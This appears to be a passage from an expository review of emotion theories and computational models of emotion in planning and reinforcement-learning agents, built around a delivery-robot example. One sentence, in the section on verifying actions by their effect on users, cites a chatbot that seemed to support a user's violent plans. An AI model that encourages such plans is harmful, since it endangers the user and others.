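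Antonio Damasio argued that the feelings people have while making a decision help them choose well. He had studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Their intelligence and memory were largely intact, but they made ruinous decisions about work and money. Damasio proposed that when people consider an option, their bodies partly re-create the state that followed similar options in the past. These bodily signals, called somatic markers, steer people away from bad options before they have analysed them. The brain can also imitate the signals without involving the body. On this hypothesis, the patients chose badly because they had lost their somatic markers.

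### The Iowa gambling task

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) devised a card game to reproduce these difficulties in the laboratory. A player receives $2,000 in play money and draws cards one at a time from any of four decks. The player wins money on every card but also loses money on some. The game ends after 100 cards, but the player does not know this in advance.

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
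|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players tried all four decks and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B.

In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara and colleagues compared ten healthy players with six patients. They measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. They also paused the game after the first 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask what the player knew and felt about it. After a few losses, the healthy players began to sweat before drawing from A or B, although they could not yet say anything was wrong with those decks. By about card 50, all ten had a hunch that A and B were riskier. By card 80, seven could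 explain why, and the other three still chose well.

The patients never developed these advance responses. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept drawing from them. Healthy players had made good choices before they knew which decks were bad, so both results seemed to support Damasio.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the open-ended questions had missed much of what players knew. They asked healthy players of the game to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the deck they would pick if they could use only one. Players who were choosing well could nearly always report knowledge that justified their choices. The game is therefore poor evidence that unconscious signals guide people before they know what to do, though a player who consciously knows a deck is bad may also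 have a bad feeling about it.

The sweating may instead reflect the size of the stakes, in which case players couldn't use it alone to tell which deck to avoid. When Tomb, Hauser and colleagues (2002) changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses, players sweated more before choosing the good decks.

Maia and McClelland's result does not explain why some patients knew which decks were bad and still chose them. Fellows and Farah (2005) offered an explanation that does not require somatic markers. Decks A and B look best at first because their large losses come only after several cards, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the losses came sooner, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy players. The patients may therefore have trouble reversing what they have learned. Researchers now give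 gambling tasks to language models too, which raises the same questions about knowledge and feeling.

### Emotions as high-stakes decisions

The psychologist Agnes Moors argues that action does not need a separate emotional route. In *The power of goal-directed processes*, Moors, Boddez and De Houwer distinguish two ways an event can lead to action. In a stimulus-driven process, the person has a stored link from a kind of event to a kind of action. In a goal-directed process, the person also represents the result an action would have and how much they value it.

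Moors and colleagues classify most appraisal theories as stimulus-driven, even though the "stimulus" may be as abstract as an uncontrollable threat. A theory that links such threats to fleeing relies on a stored rule that usually works, but not if the person is trapped. In these theories, people don't compare the utilities of the particular actions open to them before an action tendency arises.

In Moors's theory, the process starts when a person detects a gap between a state and a goal. Suppose a robot's goal is a full battery, but a trolley is blocking the charger. The robot can act to close the gap, switch to another goal or reinterpret the situation as less serious. If it acts, the option with the highest expected utility produces the action tendency. If pushing the trolley would work one time in ten and driving to another charger would work nine times in ten, with the same effort, the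 robot drives to the other charger, no matter how much a colleague is to blame for the blockage. In Frijda's account, anger might first prepare the robot to push, and a competing tendency would have to hold it back.

The result of the action then feeds back into a new comparison, and the cycle repeats until the gap closes. Jin's control loop works similarly. A person runs many such cycles at once, for goals of different importance, and the cycles compete. A cycle is emotional only because its goal matters a great deal, which is why Moors (2026) calls emotions "high-impact decisions". Liu, Tan and colleagues built an agent on this theory in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026).

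People in a rage often do things that seem to serve none of their goals. Moors and colleagues reply that the goals may be hidden. Someone who lashes out may lose a friend but repair their self-esteem, and may see no less damaging way to do it. But with enough hidden goals, one could explain any behaviour as maximising something. Moors and colleagues therefore recommend changing the value of the suspected goal, or the chance of reaching it, to see whether the behaviour changes. They cite Parkinson's finding that aggressive honking depends on the effect drivers expect it to have on others.

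Moors and colleagues argue that calculating expected utility could be automatic when there are few options and outcomes, and so need not be too slow for a sudden danger. They cite the 1997 Iowa experiment, in which players made good choices before they could explain them. Maia and McClelland's findings remove much of that support, but the argument also rests on other evidence.

Moors's theory is compatible with Mellers's. Moors points out that some theorists define utility in terms of pleasure and pain. If the outcomes people value are feelings, choosing by anticipated feeling is one form of choosing by expected utility. Frijda's account is harder to reconcile with Moors's, because in Frijda's account an appraisal can prepare a person for an action before the person has compared it with any other.

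### Tests of readiness against expected utility

Researchers who study animal learning usually test whether an action is goal-directed by training an animal to do something for food and then making the food unattractive. If the animal stops, the value of the food must have been part of what drove the action. After moderate training, animals respond less once the food is unattractive. After long training they carry on as before, which looks like a habit, but Moors and colleagues note that animals with two actions to choose from still respond less, even after long training.

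In *The role of stimulus-driven versus goal-directed processes in fight and flight tendencies*, Moors, Fini and colleagues (2019) tested whether the tendency to fight or flee depends on control over a threat or on the expected utility of each action. Thirty students played a street artist guarding a hat full of money from three thieves. The first thief was fast but weak, so only fighting worked. The second was strong but slow, so only fleeing worked. The third was fast and strong, so neither worked. If control determines the tendency, people should be inclined to fight the first two thieves and flee from the third. If expected utility determines it, they should be inclined to fight the first, flee from the second and do nothing about the third.

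The students fought the weak thief in 99% of trials and fled from the slow one in 99%. With the unbeatable thief, they most often failed to respond in time. This fits Moors's theory, but the experimenters had told the students what worked, and even a student whose first impulse was to fight the slow thief had time to reconsider.

To measure the students' first impulse, the experimenters stimulated the brain's motor area with a magnetic pulse 450 milliseconds after a thief appeared. The pulse makes the finger muscles twitch, and a bigger twitch indicates that the person was preparing to move that finger. Half the students had learned to fight with the right index finger and flee with the left, and the other half had learned the reverse. The sizes of the twitches did not match these learned responses.

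The experimenters then reanalysed the data, assuming that everybody naturally fights with the right hand and flees with the left. Now the twitches matched the most useful action for the two beatable thieves. On a normalised scale, they were larger in the fighting hand for the weak thief (1.05 against 0.99) and in the fleeing hand for the slow one (1.05 against 0.95). However, the comparison between the weak thief and the unbeatable one fitted neither account.

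The second analysis is weak evidence because the experimenters chose it after the planned one had failed. If its result is correct, half the students prepared the finger that would have lost them the money. The pulse may also have come too late to detect an earlier, stimulus-driven impulse, and a game in which a thief takes one euro probably causes little fear. Moors and colleagues say that their evidence is not conclusive.

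Many more experiments measure how quickly people move towards pleasant things and away from unpleasant ones. Phaf, Mohr and colleagues (2014), in *Approach, avoidance, and affect*, note that the size and even the direction of the effect often depend on the instructions, though *Exploring Brain Dynamics Within the Approach–Avoidance Bias* still describes these movements as automatic. *Taking a Detour* distinguishes the first movement from the final one. For example, someone who sees a friend through the window has to step away from the friend to open the door. In such cases, people favour the movement that eventually brings them closer to something pleasant or further from something unpleasant, even when it starts in the opposite direction.

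This counts against a fixed link between valence and muscle movements, but not against Frijda's theory, in which readiness concerns the relation to the object and does not specify a movement. Some evidence also suggests that threats produce more rigid responses. In *Emotional valence and contextual affordances flexibly shape approach-avoidance movements*, people adapted their movements to the situation when they saw positive pictures, but negative pictures favoured particular arm movements. *Emotions in motion*, an experiment from June 2026, examined how fear and anger differently affect the start of a step forward. A difference between two unpleasant emotions is hard to explain by valence alone. Frijda can attribute it to different action tendencies and Moors to different goals, so it does not show which theory is right.

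The sharpest recent challenges to Moors' goal-directed theory are counterexamples. In *Moors’ Eliminativism Cross-Examined* (2026), Scarantino argues that a purely goal-directed theory can't explain emotions that paralyse a person's decisions, or recalcitrant emotions, which persist against the person's own judgement. For example, an airline passenger with a recalcitrant fear is terrified despite believing that flying is safe. If beliefs about outcomes drove the passenger's urge to get off the plane, the urge should be weak. Scarantino concludes that some emotional behaviour requires a stimulus-driven process, and *Some Reflections on the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotion* likewise argues that two mechanisms are needed to explain recalcitrance.

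In a reply listed on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' publications, Moors argues that goal-directed cycles explain most of what people call emotions. The 2017 paper allows a vivid outcome to seem more likely than it is, which offers a possible answer to the case of the passenger. The passenger might say that a crash is improbable while the part of their mind imagining the crash assigns it a much higher probability. This would save the theory, but the passenger would then have two conflicting estimates of the same risk, which is close to having two mechanisms.

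Some researchers would combine the accounts. In *Demystifying the Role of Goal-Related Processes in Explaining the Effects of Emotion*, Stussi, Gaudré and Sander note that appraisal theorists concentrate on how people evaluate the event, while Moors concentrates on how they evaluate possible responses. They use both to explain why people seek or avoid information. According to *Neural Bases of Affect-Based Impulsivity*, an emotion first narrows the set of actions a person considers, and the person then compares the values of those that remain. In a robot built this way, fear of running out of battery would rule out every action that did not save charge, and the robot would calculate expected utilities only for the rest. It would decide faster, but it would make a mistake whenever fear had ruled out the best action.

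## How do planning agents choose actions from appraisals?

A planning agent has a set of actions, each with required conditions and effects, and searches for a sequence that leads from the present situation to its goals. The plan already contains much of the information needed for an appraisal, such as which goal an event threatens and whether any action would remove the threat. *A Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion* (Gratch and Marsella, 2004) builds on this overlap in EMA, a program for "virtual humans", the animated characters that people talk to in training exercises. EMA is named after Lazarus's book *Emotion and Adaptation*.

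### EMA's record of the situation

EMA keeps a record of past events, the present state of the world and possible future actions, with the causal links between them. Gratch and Marsella call this record the causal interpretation. It includes the probabilities of future outcomes, the utilities of states that matter to the agent (between −100 and 100), and the actions the agent intends to carry out. The delivery robot's record would show that it has loaded the parcel, that its battery is at 20%, and that driving to the customer may drain the battery and so prevent the delivery.

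EMA appraises every event in the record that helps or harms something of value. It derives desirability from the utilities and likelihood from the probabilities. It assigns blame to whoever carried out the action. Controllability is the chance that some known action would reverse the event, and changeability is the chance that the event will change without the agent's help. EMA can also appraise an event from someone else's point of view, which it needs for guilt.

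Reading these values off the record takes almost no time. Marsella and Gratch (2009) therefore argue in *EMA* that appraisal is always fast, and that the slow part is the perception and reasoning that update the record. They reject both the idea that people have separate fast and slow kinds of appraisal and Scherer's fixed order of checks. The robot could appraise blame immediately if it saw a colleague push the trolley in front of the charger, but if it found the trolley already there, it would first have to work out who was responsible.

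The 2004 version of EMA then gives each appraisal an emotion label, using a simplified form of the OCC scheme, and an intensity:

$$\text{intensity}=|\text{desirability}\times\text{likelihood}|$$

If the robot delivers now, it has a 0.8 chance of gaining 10, which produces hope of 8, and a 0.2 chance of losing 50, which produces fear of 10. If it recharges first, it is certain to make a late delivery worth 6. In EMA, a certain good outcome produces joy even before it happens, so this option produces joy of 6.

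In the training system, the planner prefers the course of action with the most positive and least negative affect. This rule does not settle the robot's choice, because delivering now has more positive affect and recharging has less negative affect. The robot could subtract fear from hope, but the result, 8 − 10 = −2, is the expected utility again. Gratch and Marsella accept that simple decision theory could guide the planner in a similar way. They use appraisal because one mechanism can then serve planning, speech and gesture.

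### From fear to a new plan

The robot's fear, which has an intensity of 10, is more useful when the robot takes account of what it fears, the flat battery. EMA responds to emotions through coping, which Gratch and Marsella describe as the inverse of appraisal. Coping starts from an emotion and searches the record for something that, if changed, would alter the appraisal behind it. EMA copes with the most intense emotion connected with whatever it is currently processing, after adding an adjustment for mood. When the robot is considering the delivery, that emotion is fear.

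Coping that changes the world is called problem-focused. The robot forms an intention to prevent the flat battery and searches for actions that would raise the charge. Plugging in at a charger would do so, but the robot has to be at a charger first, so it searches for a way to reach one. It finds a charger near the delivery route. Stopping there costs 2 in time and effort and cuts the risk of a flat battery from 0.2 to 0.02. The new plan is worth

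$$0.98\times 10-0.02\times 50-2=6.8$$

| Option | Hope or joy | Fear | Certain cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver now | 8 | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| Recharge first | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Deliver with a charger stop | 9.8 | 1 | 2 | 6.8 |

The robot should therefore stop at the charger on the way. This option was not on its original list, and comparing −2 with 6 would not have produced it. The robot found it because its fear was about the battery, so it looked for actions that would address the battery. The errand through the toll gate also totals −2, but there the robot is distressed about a toll it can't avoid once it sets out. Controllability is low, so EMA would not favour searching for a repair.

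Marsella and Gratch let the pattern of appraisals determine how the agent copes, without using the label "fear". They describe emotion labels as mainly a convenience, useful for choosing a facial expression. A planner without emotions could also find the charger stop by evaluating every possible plan, but a robot with 50 actions has 125,000 possible sequences of three, and most of them have nothing to do with the battery.

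Ordinary planners also work backwards from a threatened goal to actions that would protect it, and EMA borrows its repair methods from them. Appraisal adds a way to decide which threat to work on first. A utility-based planner could do this too by multiplying each possible loss by its probability, which gives the same number as the intensity of fear. The robot's advantage therefore comes from keeping track of what each part of the total utility refers to, which a designer can build in with or without a theory of emotion.

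Rank, Petta and Trappl (2004), in *Features of Emotional Planning in Software Agents*, suggest that such an agent should also remember any plan it abandons because a condition does not hold. The planner should pass on both the plan and the missing condition. If the charger on the route is occupied, the robot can then watch for it to become free.

### Changing beliefs and goals instead

Suppose that the charger on the route is broken and no other action would reduce the risk. EMA then turns to emotion-focused coping, which changes the agent's beliefs or goals. Marsella and Gratch specify when EMA prefers each strategy:

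| Strategy | What changes | When EMA prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | the agent intends an action that improves the outcome | medium or high control |
| Procrastination | the agent postpones an intention | low or moderate control, but things may change by themselves |
| Resignation | the agent drops an intention | little control |
| Distancing | the agent cares less about a threatened goal | low control |
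| Wishful thinking | a bad outcome seems less likely | low control |

Resignation can be sensible, because a robot that gives up on arriving in time stops searching for ways to do it and can use the time for something else. Wishful thinking is more dangerous. If the robot convinced itself that the risk of a flat battery was 0.05 rather than 0.2, delivering now would seem to be worth 9.5 − 2.5 = 7. It would then choose delivery over recharging, although the true value was still −2. EMA limits the damage by changing beliefs in small steps and reversing the changes when events contradict them, but this kind of coping is still a failure in a robot that has to choose well.

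Gratch and Marsella included such strategies because they wanted to model people. In one of their scenarios, a virtual doctor, Dr. Tom, treats an eleven-year-old boy who has incurable cancer and is in severe pain. Dr. Tom puts prolonging life above everything else and believes that morphine, the only effective treatment for the pain, would hasten the boy's death. The character agrees to relieve the pain and intends to give morphine, but hopes that the boy's mother will refuse. When she approves, it becomes distressed and angry at her. It may then cope by denial, lowering its estimate of the chance that morphine hastens death, which weakens its fear and anger. Because EMA stores intentions separately from utilities, an agent can work towards something it hopes will not happen.

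### Tests of EMA

Gratch and Marsella put EMA into the Mission Rehearsal Exercise, a training simulation for army officers. The trainee commands a peacekeeping unit that has collided with a civilian car and seriously injured a boy. During the exercise, the trainee talks to a virtual sergeant, a virtual medic and the boy's virtual mother. The characters' plans draw on 40 types of action and about 50 facts about the world. Fifteen cadets tried the system, and most rated the characters' behaviour as quite natural.

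A rating of "natural" is weak evidence that appraisal made the characters seem natural, because people can also see emotion in a software delay. In earlier trials, slow speech software made the characters pause before answering, and trainees took the pauses for emotional turmoil and wondered what the characters were hiding. The rating is even weaker evidence that the characters made good decisions.

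*Evaluating a Computational Model of Emotion* describes a stricter test, which compares EMA with people on a standard clinical instrument for emotion and coping. *Evaluating the modeling and use of emotion in virtual humans* concludes that EMA did quite well and that the comparison showed where it needed work. As a result, Marsella and Gratch later changed the conditions for anger. In the 2004 version, the robot would be angry at anyone to blame for an undesirable event. In the 2009 version, the robot must also have some control over the event, so a robot too weak to move the trolley would not be angry. This change brings EMA closer to Lazarus's account of anger.

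Marsella and Gratch also modelled an accident in their laboratory, when a pigeon flew in through the window while they were filming two actors. Within 2.6 seconds, one actor looked surprised and then afraid, backed away, raised an umbrella as if to hit the bird, and finally showed concern for it. In EMA's version, the bird is at first too close to hit, so the threat is uncontrollable and the agent retreats in fear. Retreating puts the bird within range of the umbrella, which gives the agent some control. Its fear then turns to anger, and it plans to strike.

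The example illustrates the theory clearly but hardly tests it. Marsella and Gratch wrote a special rule so that EMA would infer a possible attack, and labelled running away as an action that avoids it. They also set the duration of each action by hand, which they acknowledge gave them considerable freedom to fit the data. Even so, when the bird got caught in the other actor's hair, EMA predicted that the first actor would be angry, but that actor seemed worried about it.

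### Appraisals at every step in Soar

EMA appraises the results of planning, whereas Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009), in *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*, argue that an agent needs appraisals to get from perception to action at all. They start from the psychologist Allen Newell's cycle for immediate behaviour, in which the agent perceives its surroundings, encodes them as usable facts, attends to one thing, comprehends it, forms an intention and moves. It can also stop to change its task. Newell did not specify what information each step needs from the others, so Marinier and colleagues used 11 of Scherer's 16 appraisals to fill this gap.

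Perceiving and encoding produce appraisals of suddenness, unpredictability, pleasantness and relevance to the goal, which the agent uses to choose what to attend to. Comprehending produces appraisals of cause, control, help or harm to the goal, and departure from what the agent expected. The agent uses these to form an intention. It also makes a prediction and estimates how likely that prediction is to come true, then checks the prediction in the next cycle. The appraisals occur in an order much like Scherer's because some depend on the results of earlier steps.

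Marinier and colleagues built the model in Soar, the architecture that EMA also uses, and put it in a grid world resembling the game Pac-Man. The agent has to reach a goal square but senses only the four squares next to it. Suppose a wall blocks the way east to the goal. The wall is unexpected, unpleasant and on the path to the goal, so the agent will probably attend to it first. It then appraises the wall as harmful to its goal and beyond its control, and ignores it. Every other direction leads away from the goal, so the agent gives itself the easier subtask of reaching the next column to the east, in any row. A step north no longer counts as moving away, so the agent takes it.

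They also object to EMA's formula for intensity. When an agent multiplies appraisals, a single zero cancels all the others. EMA's emotions are also strongest when an outcome is certain, whereas an event that one fully expected should cause less emotion than a surprise. Their own formula has the form

$$I=\big[(1-P)(1-D)+P\,D\big]\times A$$

where *P* is the probability the agent gave its prediction, *D* is how far events departed from the prediction, from 0 to 1, and *A* is an average based on the other numerical appraisals. Suppose the delivery robot predicts with probability 0.8 that it will arrive on time. If it does, *D* is 0 and the factor in brackets is 0.2. If the battery dies, *D* is 1 and the factor is 0.8. Mellers's decision affect theory gives elation and disappointment the same weights.

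The formulas suit different purposes. Surprise is useful after an event because it indicates that the robot's expectations may be wrong, but it would mislead a robot that is choosing an action. If the robot were certain that its battery would die, the event would have an intensity of 0, so it would ignore the event when planning by this measure. EMA would give the same prospect an intensity of 50.

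Marinier and colleagues had no similar system to compare theirs with, so they evaluated it qualitatively, by whether its behaviour fitted Newell's cycle and appraisal theory. This does not show how much the appraisals help, because the agent also follows a simple programmed rule to move in any direction that is open and does not lead away from its current goal. A useful experiment would keep this rule, have the agent attend to neighbouring squares at random, and count how many more steps it took to reach the goal.

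### Emotional belief-desire-intention agents

Many planning agents follow the belief-desire-intention design, which separates what the agent takes to be true, what it wants, and what it has committed to doing. Rank and colleagues explain that commitment leaves an agent with less to reason about, because it can use its existing intentions to filter new options. The agent also needs a way to notice when it should reconsider an intention, and emotions can provide this by interrupting it.

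João Dias and Ana Paiva built such an agent in FAtiMA, an architecture for the characters in *FearNot!*, a program in which schoolchildren advise a victim of bullying. FAtiMA has a reactive layer, in which rules link events to emotions and emotions to quick responses such as crying, and a planning layer, which generates hope and fear about the character's goals. The character turns first to the goal it has the strongest emotion about. Like EMA, the character can cope by acting or by changing how it sees the situation. Marsella and colleagues cite Dias and Paiva's work as an example of restating appraisal theory in terms of planning.

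With this design, the delivery robot would consider the delivery before the recharge, because its fear (10) is stronger than its joy (6). This order is useful for planning, since the delivery is the plan that needs repair. If the robot found no repair, however, the strength of its emotions would be a bad basis for choosing what to do. Unlike the robot, the characters in *FearNot!* had to win children's empathy, and a character that makes poor decisions may do that better than one that always copes well.

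### Planning with predicted pride and shame

Some planning agents choose between plans by predicting the emotions that each would cause. *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation* (Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, 2013) describes a belief-desire-intention agent with explicit moral values, each with a degree of importance and a list of conditions that violate it. When one of those conditions holds, the agent adopts the goal of restoring the value. It then works out plans for its moral and personal goals and ranks them by their predicted emotions. Attaining a personal goal brings joy, respecting a value brings pride, and violating one brings shame. The intensity of an emotion about a goal is the importance of the goal times the plan's chance of success, reduced by the effort involved.

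Suppose the only charger on the delivery robot's route is charging somebody's wheelchair. Unplugging the wheelchair would still be worth 6.8 for the robot's delivery goals. But if the robot predicted shame of 3 and subtracted it, the total would fall to 3.8, and the robot would choose to recharge at the depot, which is worth 6. If the robot held the value behind that shame weakly enough, or the parcel were urgent enough, it would unplug the wheelchair. Battaglino and colleagues intend their model to allow this kind of lapse. In one of their examples, Max values honesty but may still steal a chocolate if he wants it enough.

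Predicted shame could be treated as a penalty on the utility of an outcome, which is how EMA treats social standards. Gratch and Marsella concede that, with this method, EMA has no explicit record of the standard to mention in conversation and can't easily tell guilt from shame. But under Battaglino and colleagues' definitions, an action deserves praise only if the agent did it for the sake of a value, whereas it deserves blame if it endangers a value, whatever the motive. The robot can expect pride if it leaves the wheelchair plugged in out of respect for its owner, but not if it does so because the plug is stuck, although the outcome is the same. A utility function would have to score motives as well as outcomes to reproduce this.

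Battaglino and colleagues want to simulate how people weigh values in practice, for use in virtual companions and counsellors. They say they are not building an ideal model of moral deliberation, so an agent like Max could meet their standard and still choose badly.

### Ruling out plans by their effect on a person

*Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming* (Brännström and Nieves, 2026) uses appraisal to restrict what an agent may do to a person. An action language is a formal notation for stating what actions do and when they are possible. The paper's language, C-MT, also describes how an agent's actions change a person's emotions. It represents each emotion as a combination of appraisals from psychologist Ira Roseman's theory, such as whether events fit the person's goals, who is accountable for them, and how much the person can do about them.

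The designer then writes rules that forbid certain changes in the user's emotions. A program called a solver finds every sequence of actions that obeys these rules. The emotions are the user's, so they do not motivate the agent, but they still affect action selection because the rules exclude any plan that would lead the user through a forbidden change. Checking the whole sequence matters because a series of steps that look harmless could still end badly. Brännström and Nieves cite a man who exchanged several thousand messages with a chatbot, which seemed to support his violent plans, before he tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II.

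They show how to encode two psychological principles as rules. The hedonic principle favours more positive and less negative emotion, and the utilitarian principle favours useful emotions. With a strict hedonic rule, the delivery robot might be unable to tell a hopeful customer that the parcel will be late. A utilitarian rule could allow the message, because a disappointed customer can make other arrangements.

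Brännström and Nieves evaluated the language formally and by experiment. Formal verification can give a stronger guarantee than a rating from cadets because it covers every sequence the model allows, but the guarantee applies only to the modelled person. If the robot's rules wrongly predict that a late parcel will leave the customer calm, the solver will accept a message that makes the customer furious.

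### Hand-written rules and believable behaviour

The common complaint that programmers write these agents' emotions by hand was fair about early systems. Clark Elliott's Affective Reasoner (1992) needed separate rules for each subject, such as a rule that a goal in a football match is desirable if the agent supports the team that scored. EMA derives desirability from plans and utilities instead, so the same appraisal rules work for a dying patient and a traffic accident.

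The programmer must still supply the actions, probabilities and utilities, and Gratch and Marsella entered Dr. Tom's preferences as fixed numbers. Any planner that does not learn has the same problem, including one that only maximises utility. The problem is more serious for rules that exist only because of the emotion model, such as EMA's order of preference among coping strategies. *Formalizing Cognitive Appraisal* traces the difficulty to psychology. Appraisal theorists rarely describe mental processes as algorithms, so programmers supply the missing details with methods from artificial intelligence. If the program then behaves plausibly, it is hard to tell whether this is due to the theory or to the programmer's additions.

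Using data from people does not fully solve this. *EEGS* (Ojha, Vitale and Williams, 2020) describes an emotion model for social robots that bases its first, quick reaction to an event on scores people gave for particular scenarios. A robot that met an event outside those scenarios would need a new score. Ojha and colleagues also complain that modellers publish too little technical detail for others to benchmark their systems, and they give formulas for their own. But their model outputs only a socially acceptable emotion, and whatever program receives it chooses the action.

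The complaint about believability is harder to answer. Marsella and colleagues explain that researchers judge emotion models by different standards depending on their purpose: psychologists by fidelity to human emotion, researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics by performance, and those who work with users by whether the models improve interaction. They add that researchers rarely compare models. EMA's tests measured fidelity and interaction, which were the right standards for virtual humans. A delivery robot would need a test of performance. Two robots would have the same planner, knowledge and time to think, but only one would use appraisals to direct its search, and the test would compare the total value of their deliveries.

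Matthias Scheutz (2001) came closer to such a test in an experiment that Rank and colleagues describe. Simulated creatures foraged for what they needed to survive. Some had affective states, and others had a memory and could plan routes. In some environments, the affective creatures were more likely to survive than the planners, and they also did better than creatures in which affect and planning competed for control. This performance shows that a simple signal can beat deliberation. But the affective states were variables for things like hunger and thirst, and involved no blame or search for repairs, so the result supports guiding behaviour by simple needs much more than it supports EMA.

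## How do reinforcement learning agents compute and use emotions?

A planning agent can appraise a threat to its battery because its plan records what the battery is for. A reinforcement learning agent may have no plan, so its designer has to compute emotions from its rewards, its estimates of future reward, its history of where it has been, and sometimes a learned model of what its actions do. The designer also has to decide what those emotions should change.

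### Where emotions come from and what they do

The survey by Moerland and colleagues separates the source of an emotion from its effect. Most of the agents it covers compute emotions from internal needs such as energy, from appraisals such as how new a situation is, or from their rewards and values. In a few, the designer linked an emotion directly to a sensor, so that a bump causes frustration. The table shows what the emotion can change.

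| What changes | How | What the delivery robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | the agent adds a number based on the emotion to its reward | lose a point whenever it is distressed |
| State | the agent treats the emotion as part of its situation | learn one set of action values for when it is afraid and another for when it is calm |
| Learning settings | the emotion adjusts how the agent learns | learn faster while it is stressed |
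| Action choice | the emotion adjusts how the agent picks an action | try unusual routes when frustrated |
| Nothing | the agent only records or displays the emotion | turn on a red light when distressed |

Designers use the same emotion word for very different computations, so one has to read the formula to find out what an agent's "fear" does. Anger comes from a lack of progress in one of the surveyed agents, from falling rewards in another, and from a mixture of hunger, homesickness and high energy in a third. Fear sets the learning rate in a design by Shi and colleagues. In one by von Haugwitz and colleagues, it lowers the discount factor, so the agent gives less weight to distant rewards. Appraisals vary as much. An agent's sense of control may depend on how often it has visited a place, whether obstacles surround it, or how often it has succeeded. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional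 Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2026) still lists computing appraisals among the field's difficulties.

### Joy and distress as prediction errors

*A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) proposes that all emotions are manifestations of the prediction error. Joy is a positive error, meaning that things have just become better than the agent expected, and distress is a negative error.

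Suppose the delivery robot drives to the depot to recharge and expects a total of 6. It finds the charger closed. Its best remaining option is a charger further away, and it now expects a total of 2. It has received no reward on this step, and there is no discounting, so

$$\delta=0+1\times 2-6=-4$$

The robot is distressed, even though it still expects a positive total. Broekens gives a similar example with money. Someone who has a million and loses half of it ends up as rich as someone who has just won their first half million, but the two feel very different.

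If the charger stays closed, the robot's prediction error shrinks with each visit. With a learning rate of 0.1, its expectation falls from 6 to 5.6 after the first visit, so the next visit produces an error of −3.6. By the eleventh visit the error is only −1.4. Broekens sees the same pattern in people, citing a study in which lottery winners were no happier a year later. That joy fades is a good argument against equating it with reward or value, because both stay high for someone who stays rich. It is weaker evidence that joy is a prediction error, since any theory in which joy depends on how outcomes compare with expectations, such as Mellers's decision affect theory, also implies that joy fades.

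The theory has limits, several of which Broekens acknowledges. It does not explain why music or jokes move people. Anger and guilt require an agent to work out who caused an event, which standard reinforcement learning cannot do. Broekens also does not count surprise as an emotion, because it has no valence, or rage, because it is a built-in response. These exclusions follow from the theory's definition of emotion, but they remove cases that might have counted against the theory.

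The theory adds nothing to how the agent selects actions, because any Q-learning robot already computes the −4 and lowers its estimate accordingly. Broekens accepts this, writing that the adjustment of value drives behaviour and fear does not. Broekens does not claim that such a machine feels anything, since simulating an emotion doesn't produce a feeling, just as simulating a storm doesn't produce rain. The −4 also isn't about anything in particular, so the robot can't tell from it what has gone wrong.

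### Hope and fear

In Broekens's theory, fear is a negative prediction error that arises while an agent imagines the future, and hope is a positive one. Both require a model of what might happen next. Broekens recalls that his six-year-old son climbed rocks without fear, while his wife was afraid just holding the boy near a ravine, because she could imagine him falling. Disappointment and relief come later, when events turn out worse than the agent hoped or better than it feared.

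An earlier version of the theory did without a model. *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear* (2015) treated a positive state value as hope and a negative one as fear. A robot that expected −2 from its delivery would then be slightly afraid and could not hope at all, although it had an 80% chance of success. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2016), in *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, objected that a value averages good and bad outcomes. Their agent instead looks for the single future state with the most hopeful or most frightening combination of probability and prediction error. If only one path leads to each state, their formulas simplify to

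$$\text{hope}=\max_{s'}\,P(s')\big[R(s')+\gamma^{d}V(s')-V(s_0)\big]$$

$$\text{fear}=\min_{s'}\,P(s')\big[R(s')+\gamma^{d}V(s')-V(s_0)\big]$$

Here *P(s′)* is the chance of reaching the future state *s′*, *R(s′)* is the reward collected on the way, *d* is the number of steps, and *V(s₀)* is the value of the present state.

Suppose the delivery robot has set out and can't turn back, so the value of its state is −2. Its hope of delivering the parcel is 0.8 × (10 + 2) = 9.6, and its fear of a flat battery is 0.2 × (−50 + 2) = −9.6. The two are equal in size because there are only two outcomes and their probability-weighted errors sum to zero. EMA gave the same delivery a hope of 8 and a fear of 10 because it measures outcomes from zero instead of from the expected value.

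This kind of fear again has an object, because the robot can identify the future state that produced it. The fear also depends on how the robot behaves. Suppose the robot is still at the depot, where recharging is worth 6, and it picks an action at random one time in ten. These random choices give it a 0.05 chance of delivering now by mistake, so its fear of a flat battery is small, at 0.05 × 0.2 × (−50 − 6) = −0.56.

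In a simulated walk beside a cliff, Moerland and colleagues found that where an agent became afraid depended on how it chose its moves. An agent that sometimes moved at random was most afraid right at the edge, since it might step off. Another agent also made bad moves, but the worse a move was, the less often the agent made it. This agent hardly considered stepping off, but it became afraid further from the edge, because it might wander onto a slippery path that ran along the cliff.

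In a second task, the agent drove a taxi, and its attempts to drop off its passenger failed 30% of the time. It showed no hope after its first success, because it had never seen a drop-off fail and so treated success as certain. Hope appeared only after the first failure. The agent simulates a limited number of possible futures, and simulating too few can make it miss a danger. It detected the cliff from every distance tested when it simulated 100 futures of four steps each, but sometimes missed it with 15.

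The agents showed believable patterns of hope and fear, but these emotions had no effect on what the agents did. The program computes both emotions, then chooses an action using only ordinary action values.

### Emotions for people to read

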